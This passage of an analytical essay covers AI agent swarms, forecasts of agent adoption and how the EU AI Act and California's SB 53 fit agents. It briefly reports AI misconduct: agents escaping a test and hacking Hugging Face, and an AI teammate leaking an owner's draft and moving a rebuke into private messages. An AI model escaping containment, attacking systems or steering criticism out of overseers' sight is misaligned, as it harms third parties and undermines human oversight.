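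He sees four ways for companies to go further. An AI can join a team as a colleague, or staff can share the instructions and skills they have developed for it. More radically, a company can hand whole processes to agents, with few people involved, or run its work through a common AI system.

Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner didn't want others to see, and bothered senior staff with minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in a shared channel to stop talking, it sent a private message asking to take such feedback "offline".

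This clumsiness is consistent with the success of the mathematical swarm. OpenAI's agents all had the same goal and no reason to hide an unfinished idea. People in a company have different interests, and much of what they know about one another is not written down. Agents may therefore learn to organise 10,000 copies of themselves well before they can fit into a team of six people.

### Ten thousand copies of one model

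The main objection to treating a swarm as a unit is that it is one model running many times. Its members have the same weights, so they tend to have the same blind spots, and they have the same owner. On this view, OpenAI's result is evidence about the model, and the number of agents only measures how much computation the company used.

The part of this about shared errors can be made precise. Suppose that a model's blind spots put a share *c* of problems beyond any of its copies, and that on the remaining problems each copy fails independently with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is

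(1 − *c*)(1 − *qᴺ*)

If *c* is 30 percent and *q* is 90 percent, a single agent solves 7 percent of problems, ten agents solve 46 percent, 100 agents solve almost 70 percent and 10,000 agents solve 70 percent. Only a better model, new information or a new way of combining the agents' work could raise the 70 percent limit.

One advantage of copies, Tomašev and colleagues point out, is that agents built on the same model may be less likely to work at cross purposes. But their similarity can also make a bad idea spread, as it did in the debates among five copies of a small model.

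Agents also stop being interchangeable once they have worked separately, so treating them as independent copies is incomplete. By the third day, an agent trying to prove that fluids stay smooth would have had quite different material in its context from one trying to prove the opposite, and neither set of notes was in the weights. If one agent's failed attempt gives another the step it was missing, the group can solve a problem that no copy would have solved alone, and the limit in the formula no longer applies.

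In principle, one agent could often do the same by keeping good notes and trying each approach in turn, as a defender of the model might argue. Shared memory is part of the harness, and a single agent can read a folder as well as 10,000 can. But it can't pursue two incompatible approaches at the same time, and after a century of work its notes would take a long time to read.

OpenAI also moved its swarm to a further trained version of the model when one became available during the run, and the work continued. If the main unit is whatever keeps its identity over time, the swarm as a whole fits better than the weights, because its messages and partial results carried over when the weights changed. But OpenAI evidently thought a better model was worth switching to mid-run, which suggests that the model still explained a good part of the performance.

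Some behaviour occurs only in groups. Agents can copy one another until they are all working on the same mediocre idea, or each can assume that another has already checked the delivery note. Mollick mentions a more worrying case, the "Hugging Face Incident", in which AIs formed unplanned teams and used them to attack a website. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. A developer that tested agents only individually would miss these failures, even if every agent ran on the same weights.

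The model a swarm runs on is probably the most useful thing to know when predicting whether the swarm can solve a new kind of problem. But one has to watch the agents together to predict whether they will waste their budget on one bad idea or do something nobody asked for.

### One firm's swarm and a market of many owners

Shared ownership affects who controls a swarm more than how well it performs. OpenAI could move thousands of agents to another problem, change their model or stop them all, but nobody could do this with agents that belong to different people and interact in a market.

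| | One firm's swarm | Agents with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The firm sets a common goal | Each owner sets its own |
| Information | Agents have reason to share what they find | Agents may withhold or misstate it |
| Models | Usually one | Often several |
| Control | The firm can stop every agent | Each owner can stop only its own |

Tomašev and colleagues allow that agents may form something like a company, which acts as a single body with its own aims, or may trade as people do on a financial market, where prices combine what many participants know. They develop the market idea from *Virtual Agent Economies*, another 2025 paper led by Tomašev. An agent with spare capacity could offer to analyse data cheaply, and another could buy the analysis without knowing how it was made. The market might then do things that nobody designed it to do.

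Personal agents are creating a simple version of this. Mollick's Muse noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted American Airlines to request an extension. He expects agents like it to overwhelm companies' customer service. Suppose an airline grants such requests because only one customer in twenty makes them. If every customer has an agent that always asks, the airline will get twenty times as many requests and may well stop granting any. Each agent would have served its user properly, and nobody could have predicted the result by testing a single agent.

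A market with many owners may still depend on only a few models. If the airline's agent and most of its customers' agents ran on the same model, a flaw in it could affect both sides of most negotiations. The objection about copies would then apply to the market too, even though no single company controlled it.

It would also be hard to tell when such a network had become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve tasks in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of work. OpenAI could count every message its swarm sent, but in a market each owner would normally see only the messages to and from its own agents.

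## Forecasts of a shift to agents and how they have fared

A forecast about agents can mean that they will work, that companies will adopt them, or that they will replace the model as the thing people buy and regulate. Forecasters often merge these claims, though one can come true without the others. A supplier might test an invoice agent successfully but never give it access to the ledger, or might use it every day and still pay for a model by the token.

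### The year of agents or the decade

On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that AI agents "may" for the first time "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A forecast that something "may" happen can't be wrong, so scoring this one as if he had written "will" is more useful.

For the first half of Altman's forecast to come true, companies had to give agents regular work. They did in programming, but the evidence is thinner in other fields. Gartner (2025), a technology advisory firm, surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June of that year. It found that 75 percent were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15 percent were even considering agents that work without human oversight. The 15 percent figure doesn't count against Altman's forecast, because new employees have supervisors too. The 75 percent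 figure overstates regular use, because it includes pilots.

The second half of Altman's forecast required a change in what companies produce, and job cuts alone don't show one. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, all of which were at least piloting agents or other automation. Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff about as often as companies with modest or negative returns. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks the forecast as missed. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", which is a claim about ability, not company output. On the evidence, the first half of the forecast came true for programmers,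 but the second did not come true in 2025.

Others at OpenAI had gone further and called 2025 the "year of agents". *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, names the company's president, Greg Brockman, as one of them. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, answered that it would be the "decade of agents". He used Claude and Codex daily and found them impressive. But he compared an agent to an employee or intern, and said people didn't prefer to give agents that person's work because agents "just don't work". He thought they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly, and didn't remember what people told them.

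Karpathy expected it to take "about a decade to work through all of those issues". He admitted that the number was an intuition, formed over some 15 years of watching how predictions about AI turned out. At OpenAI he had also worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to build it on. It learned almost nothing because it so rarely reached a reward by chance.

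Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day before he heard the interview, and he pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition. The year qualifies if an agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps in a harness, but it clearly doesn't if an agent is something a manager would choose over an intern.

Karpathy's forecast runs to about 2035, so it is too early to score, but some of the obstacles he listed have shrunk quickly. Dots, for example, use their own computers and remember what their users tell them. If he meant that an agent should get better at a job by doing it, as an intern does, stored notes only partly meet that requirement. A decade now looks like a long estimate for computer use, but it may still be about right for an agent whose work nobody has to check.

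### Gartner's percentages

Most of the dated forecasts about adoption come from two Gartner press releases, Gartner (2025) of 25 June and Gartner (2025) of 26 August.

| Made | Forecast | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | A count of projects started and cancelled |
| June 2025 | 33% of business applications include agentic AI | 2028 | A census of applications |
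| June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | An agreed way to count decisions |
| August 2025 | 40% of business applications have task-specific agents | End of 2026 | A census of applications |
| August 2025 | A third of agent deployments combine agents with different skills | 2027 | A survey of deployments |
| August 2025 | A third of user experiences move from applications to agents | 2028 | Usage records for both |

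Gartner's two forecasts about business applications are hard to reconcile. In June, it expected the share with agents to reach 33 percent by 2028, but in August it expected 40 percent by the end of 2026. The definitions may differ, but an application with a task-specific agent seems to include agentic AI. Gartner also wrote "up to 40%" at one point in the August release, which any lower figure would satisfy.

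The 40 percent forecast is for the end of 2026. Even if it proves correct, it will be weak evidence of use, because a software company can add an agent to its product that no customer turns on. Gartner's 2026 review of agent technology, as reported by the website Enterprise DNA, found that only 17 percent of organisations have deployed agents, while more than 60 percent expect to within two years. The 17 percent is far below the 75 percent in the 2025 survey, but the two samples differ, and many of the 75 percent were presumably running pilots.

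The cancellation forecast has become the best known of the set. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, was still building its headline on it in September 2026. It has another year to run, and the evidence that seems to support it mostly measures something else. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This counts firms, not projects, and it covers all kinds of AI. If each project has a chance *q* of cancellation and a firm runs *n* of them, the share of firms that cancel at least one is

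1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With five projects per firm, a cancellation rate of only 13 percent is enough for half of all firms to have abandoned something.

A high cancellation rate would not show that agents had failed, either. In the same June release, Gartner described "agent washing", in which sellers relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Cancelling a relabelled chatbot is not evidence that agents fail. Cancellations can also rise with adoption, because companies start more trials when trials are cheap. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) cites a Gartner projection that spending on agents will grow by 139 percent in 2026, to $206.5 billion. This is also a forecast, but spending could grow that much even if companies cancelled two projects in five.

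Adoption of agents has often outpaced their performance. In an October 2025 survey of people who manage marketing technology, Gartner (2025) found that 81 percent were piloting or using agents. Of those, 45 percent said that the agents on sale did not perform as promised. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40 percent of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive.

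Forecasts that count agents are also hard to check, because it is unclear what counts as one agent. *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) reports the firm's prediction that Fortune 500 companies will each run 150,000 agents by 2028, up from about 15 in 2025. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, or more than twentyfold every year. One request can start many agents, and OpenAI's mathematical swarm could count as 10,000 agents or as one project. A company could therefore reach 150,000 in an afternoon without changing how it works. To make the forecast checkable, Gartner would have to specify how long an agent must last and whether copies count separately.

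Survey results also depend heavily on the question asked. Blake cites a September 2026 index by the consultancy BCG in which nearly half of companies get meaningful value from AI, up from about 5 percent a year earlier. A month later, Moore (2026) reported in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that 3 percent had met their goals for productivity and savings. Both may be true, because a company can get meaningful value and still miss an ambitious goal. In a survey of 1,303 people at larger organisations, Gartner (2026) found that 22 percent had spread AI across several business units or put it first in how they work. None of these figures covers agents separately from other AI.

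### One developer's copies

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, makes more specific predictions about agents. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month. In mid-2025, companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but these "struggle to get widespread usage", while coding agents begin to work "more like employees". By late 2026, people who can "manage and quality-control teams of AIs" earn a great deal. In January 2027 every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of an AI team, and later the many copies of OpenBrain's model work as a collective.

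*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the forecast's co-authors, rates the description of personal agents as correct, since OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could book a trip but had few users. It also rates the prediction about coding agents as fairly accurate. Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. By late 2026 personal agents were attracting far more interest, as the ten million Muse accounts show.

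Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They have an interest in the result, but they still found their own scenario too fast. The scenario had agents scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, with OpenAI's annualised figure reaching about $20 billion at the end of the year against a forecast of $18 billion.

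The pace gives a rough way to redate the scenario's later events. If the scenario puts an event *t* months after April 2025 and the world moves at a fraction *r* of the scenario's speed, the event should arrive *t*/*r* months after April 2025. At 75 percent, the scenario's January 2027, which is 21 months in, corresponds to August 2027, and its December 2027 corresponds to late 2028. Even the well-paid managers of AI teams would not be due until mid-2027.

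It is therefore too early to score the prediction about the collective, but one part of it appeared earlier than predicted. In September 2026, OpenAI used a swarm of thousands of copies of one model to work on a single mathematical problem. The scenario's collective, by contrast, does the company's own research month after month and increasingly directs itself. For the prediction to come true, a developer would have to hand much of its research to a standing organisation of agents.

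### Whether adoption was underestimated too

Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

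The largest forecasting errors were about capability. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI's swarm did so in 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would complete long tasks. The research group METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and then tests whether AI can do it. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track. In March 2025 he had called agents "the next stage of scaling", and his implied prediction that agents would work has held up well.

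The pattern is weaker for adoption, where forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for its largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

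But these figures combine chat with agents. Revenue can also rise without any new company adopting agents if existing customers use more tokens, which agents make very easy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and they were right. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasts about agents in companies tended to err the other way, by expecting change too soon. Altman's forecast about company output was too early, and Gartner's forecast of 40 percent for business applications looks ambitious beside its finding that 17 percent of organisations have deployed agents. Part of the reason may be that Altman sells agents and Gartner sells advice about them, while superforecasters do neither. These forecasts also depend on more than progress in models. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but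 the supplier with the invoice agent has to decide what the agent may access, who checks its work and who takes over when it fails, and better models shorten that process without removing it.

Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months. By that rule, the change Altman forecast within one year would take one to three years, arriving by the end of 2027 at the latest. His claim about company output could therefore still come true.

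### Replacing the model

None of these forecasters put a date on agents replacing the model as the main unit. Gartner comes closest, predicting that a third of user experiences will move to "agentic front ends" by 2028, which it expects to bring new ways of charging. In its best case, agents generate about 30 percent of business application revenue by 2035, or more than $450 billion, up from 2 percent in 2025. But in that forecast agents replace applications rather than models. An accountant would ask an agent about missing cartons instead of opening the accounts software, and the agent's maker might still buy a model by the token.

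Naveen Rao predicted that providers of closed models would stop selling access through APIs by 2027 or 2028. This prediction is a better test because it directly concerns the sale of models. It has not come true so far, but the deadline has not passed.

A forecasting question on this subject needs a measure, and the obvious one is whether a leading developer earns more from agents than from model access. Such a question would be nearly impossible to resolve at present, because companies mostly don't report the two separately in their accounts.

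## 2023 to 2026: laws written for models and the first rules for agents

A law has to define what it regulates, while a company can report its income from agents and models together. Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in the United States and Europe made the model central to their definitions, which was reasonable at the time.

Few companies could train a leading model, so a regulator could watch a handful of developers instead of every business that used their models. A safeguard in a model would also reach every product built on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data. The model's developer can do this once, and more reliably than dozens of firms working separately on their own agents.

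Training also involves a quantity that the developer can estimate before it starts. For the usual kind of network, the number of operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data needs about 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report safety tests of certain models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by then the European Union had adopted a compute threshold of its own, and California followed that September.

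The formula leaves out everything that turns a model into an agent, so *C* is the same for a model in a chat window and for that model with access to a company's bank account. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run the model. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token written. If the model in OpenAI's mathematical swarm used 200 billion weights per token, writing the swarm's 130 billion tokens took about 5 × 10²² operations, or a two-thousandth of 10²⁶. A compute threshold therefore can't distinguish one agent from 10,000, and adding the computation used to run them would hardly help.

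### Two objects in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act began as a law about products. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt with AI systems according to their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, so the Act that came into force in August 2024 regulates both systems and models.

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and other companies can build into their products. Its provider must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause harm across the whole EU market or society. The provider must then test the model for such risks, reduce them,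 secure the model and report serious incidents, in addition to the other duties. All these duties took effect in August 2025.

The duties for a system depend on what it is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It classes a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, which include hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. In mid-2026, EU legislators postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products because the technical standards were not ready.

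Agents come under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, although the Act has no separate category for agents. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that a powerful model does not make an agent high-risk. An agent that summarises internal documents may be subject to few duties, but it may become high-risk if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, even though its model has not changed. The Act's rules for systems therefore already regulate something closer to the agent than to the model.

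Even the rules for models take some account of the harness. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to test how a model behaves with tools and as part of a larger system, as well as how it answers single questions. A provider that follows the code gets a presumption of compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, which makes Muse, has refused to sign.

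### California's higher threshold

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

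Legislators added the revenue test to spare start-ups. They first set it at $100 million, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the law applies to only a handful of companies, and that critics fear a "regulatory cliff", where developers stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties.

According to a second California State Assembly analysis, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an incident Mollick cites as an example of unplanned teamwork. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

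The definition of a critical safety incident makes that position understandable. Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer in this way. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

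Other states have adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two newly signed laws that widen the state's approach by letting independent organisations and registered auditors assess AI systems as well as models. It also describes further proposals that the state has not adopted.

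### Models that fall below the line

Which models a law covers can depend heavily on its compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), quotes the further remark that many "used considerably less" and reports that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts.

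The two laws treat such models quite differently.

| Training computation | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Not a frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | Not a frontier model | Systemic risk only if the Commission designates it |

Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" suggests that it has, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic must publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report with each new model and to report critical incidents apply to frontier models, so the law might not require Anthropic to report an accident involving an agent that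 runs on a smaller Claude model, however capable the agent is. The revenue test doesn't change this, since Anthropic earns far more than $500 million.

The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) warned that more efficient training could produce more capable and riskier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators had also foreseen this problem, so starting in 2027, the California Department of Technology must report annually on whether the law's definitions still fit.

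The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A model that used less would escape the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, including its autonomy and use of tools. Most of the Claude models in question are probably still above 10²⁵, though "considerably less" leaves some doubt. The tenfold margin will not last forever. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would need less than 10²⁵ after about 25 months.

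### Who answers for a harmful payment

Suppose the supplier from the carton dispute is in the EU and buys an agent that pays refunds. The software firm that sells the agent uses one company's model to read emails, a second company's model to decide what to do, and a third company's tool to make bank transfers. A fraudster posing as a customer emails new bank details. The first model extracts the details accurately, the second approves the refund, and the tool sends €40,000 to the fraudster.

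The Act defines a system's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The software firm is therefore the provider, although it trained neither model. The supplier is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority. The companies that developed the two models are providers of general-purpose models. The maker of the payment tool has no role under the Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so the maker's responsibilities depend mainly on its contract with the software firm.

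| Party | Role | Main duties | Bearing on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model companies | Model providers | Document the models; manage any systemic risk | One fraud is too small to be a systemic risk |
| Software firm | System provider | If high-risk: robustness, logs, human oversight | The closest fit |
| Supplier | Deployer | If high-risk: follow instructions, monitor the agent | Might catch the error |
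| Tool maker | None | Those in its contract | Depends on the contract |

These roles can change. If the supplier had assembled the agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. If it had bought a general-purpose agent and given it a high-risk purpose, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Since the 2026 amendments, the agent's original provider would then have to share technical documents and known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. A software firm that heavily retrained one of the models could become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for retraining of one third of the computation used to train the original model.

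The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that private use of AI is outside the Act. If someone's personal agent had paid the fraudster from a household account, there would have been a provider but no deployer with duties.

Article 15 of the Act, which covers robustness, is the most relevant to the refund. It requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A robust refund agent would confirm a change of bank account through something other than the email announcing it. Article 14, on human oversight, would also help because it requires that a person be able to stop the system.

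However, paying refunds is not on the list of high-risk purposes, so neither article is likely to apply. In most cases, the Act leaves providers to classify their own systems, which can be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would class a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses. An agent sold for any kind of office work might therefore have to meet Article 15 even if its owner used it only for refunds, while an agent sold solely for refunds would not.

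Even a high-risk agent would not have to comply until December 2027. If the payment went out today, the only duty likely to apply to the software firm's agent would be transparency, such as telling customers they were dealing with AI, and that would not stop the transfer.

Article 14 might also not help much once it applied. A stop button lets a person halt an agent in a "safe state", but halting an agent that has already sent money to a fraudster does not undo the payment. Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. The software firm would have to design oversight measures and explain them to the supplier, but the Act does not clearly require the supplier to use them. The supplier might turn off human approval of each refund because it slowed the work.

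The Act gives people no right to sue under it, so to recover the money the supplier would have to rely on its contract with the software firm, the general law of liability or the rules on payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that providers of agents have duties under the EU's data protection law and its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. These duties could matter if the fraudster had exploited a security weakness, but they don't settle who bears the loss from a bad decision.

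### Artifacts, many hands and a small office

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act covers agents but fits them poorly. They trace the poor fit to three general problems, one of which is that the Act regulates artifacts, meaning models and systems whose risks regulators can supposedly identify before sale. But an agent's risks depend heavily on where it works and what it is allowed to do there.

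They illustrate this with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. It lost money at first. Better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as chief executive, improved the results considerably in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A regulator who had approved the system after seeing the later results at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would perform at the newspaper.

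The criticism is slightly too broad, because the Act classifies systems by purpose and requires providers to monitor high-risk ones after they go on sale. The Act's weakness is that a developer or customer can give an agent new tools and permissions without changing its official purpose. An invoice agent with a £50 payment limit and one with no limit could belong to the same class, although the second could do far more damage.

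Gardhouse and colleagues see an alternative in the laws of California and New York, where the main duties depend more on the developer than on the model. They acknowledge that these laws may miss capable agents from smaller companies. Kaplan's figures suggest another problem with SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law still relies on the model to determine which companies are covered and which of their models are subject to the reporting rules.

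The next problem, known as "many hands", is that nobody has both the knowledge and the control needed to manage an agent's risks. In the refund case, the model companies know their models' weaknesses but not which accounts the agent can reach. The software firm knows how the parts connect, but it relies on what the model companies disclose. The supplier sees the agent at work but may be unable to inspect any part of it. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to their system, but establishing that link could be hard when the evidence is spread across five companies.

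This is harder when the agents belong to different firms, because no single firm can see how they all interact. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, pool the information that companies must already report under the Act. That would help with patterns across many incidents, but probably not with a transfer that takes seconds.

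Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company developed the system and its model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore be the main supervisor of a personal agent from OpenAI that ran on OpenAI's model. A national authority would supervise the refund agent, while the AI Office would supervise its two models. A firm that follows the advice to rent its models may face more complicated supervision than a developer that supplies everything itself.

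Finally, regulators have few staff. The AI Office had about 125 in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The research group METR employs 30 people, mostly to study the risks of agents. The AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap, but it is still likely to deter many of the people who know how to test agents.

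Regulators' capacity limits any law about agents, even a well-designed one. A regulator can read a report on each of a few dozen leading models, but if companies deploy thousands of agents and keep changing the agents' tools, the regulator can at best inspect a sample.

### A review that finds an empty layer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book released as a preprint in October, compares a wider range of rules, including the laws of the EU, India, China and the United States and two voluntary standards. The standards are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The book divides an AI system into eight layers, including its training data, model, memory, agent and actions, and scores how far each set of rules covers each layer.

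A layer scores 0 if no provision applies to it, 1 if a rule applies only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty applies, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it. The model layer averages 2.3 and the agent layer 0.3. The agent layer scores 0 under all four legal regimes and 1 under both voluntary standards.

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary product called MedScan AI, which reads chest X-rays in an Indian clinic with no doctor on duty and can order a further test by itself. They call such a system "compliant yet ungoverned" because the company could comply with every applicable rule, yet no rule would determine which tests the system may order or require a record of who gave it that authority.

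Their scoring is inconsistent at the agent layer. NIST's framework gets a 1 for mentioning agents, and the ISO standard gets a 1 for listing autonomy as a factor in assessing risk. But the EU Act also makes autonomy and tool use relevant to whether a model poses systemic risk, and its Code of Practice covers agentic use, so by the same standard it should get at least a 1. China's AI Safety Governance Framework should also get a 1, because it lists agents among the risks.

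The zero for the United States is doubtful too. Darapaneni and colleagues cite section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. The section allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its drafters were thinking of the simple software of the 1990s, but it addresses a central question about agents, which is whether a program can make commitments for its owner.

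| Rules | Score in the review | Score on a consistent reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 0 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 1 |
| United States | 0 | 1 |
| NIST framework | 1 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these corrections, the agent layer matches the review's average for actions (0.8) but remains far below its average for models. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. The major regimes cover agents, but only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, and none imposes a specific, enforceable duty governing what an agent may decide or what authority it may pass to another agent.

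Darapaneni and colleagues also argue that when an agent chains together systems from several providers, the chain as a whole has no provider. The refund case suggests otherwise, because a firm that assembles such a chain and sells it under its own name fits the Act's definition of a provider. The argument is stronger when nobody assembles the chain, for example if a customer's agent negotiates with the agents of a supplier and a carrier.

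The review's score of 1 for the EU on actions may be too high. It is based mainly on the stop button and the deployer's duty to monitor, which apply only to high-risk systems. MedScan AI would be high-risk because it is a medical device, but most agents that pay bills or answer customers would not be.

### Guidance that names agents

Governments have also begun to publish documents specifically about agents, though most are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and prepare its users.

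This advice fits the refund case better than the EU's high-risk list does, because it starts from what the agent can do. The supplier would have to consider how much money the agent could send and whether a change of bank account needed a second check. But a company that ignored the framework would face no penalty.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative's topics include the security and identity of agents and whether agents from different companies can work together. In March, NIST published a report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST's standards do not by themselves bind private companies, but they can gain some force if a customer writes them into a contract or a court treats them as evidence of reasonable care.

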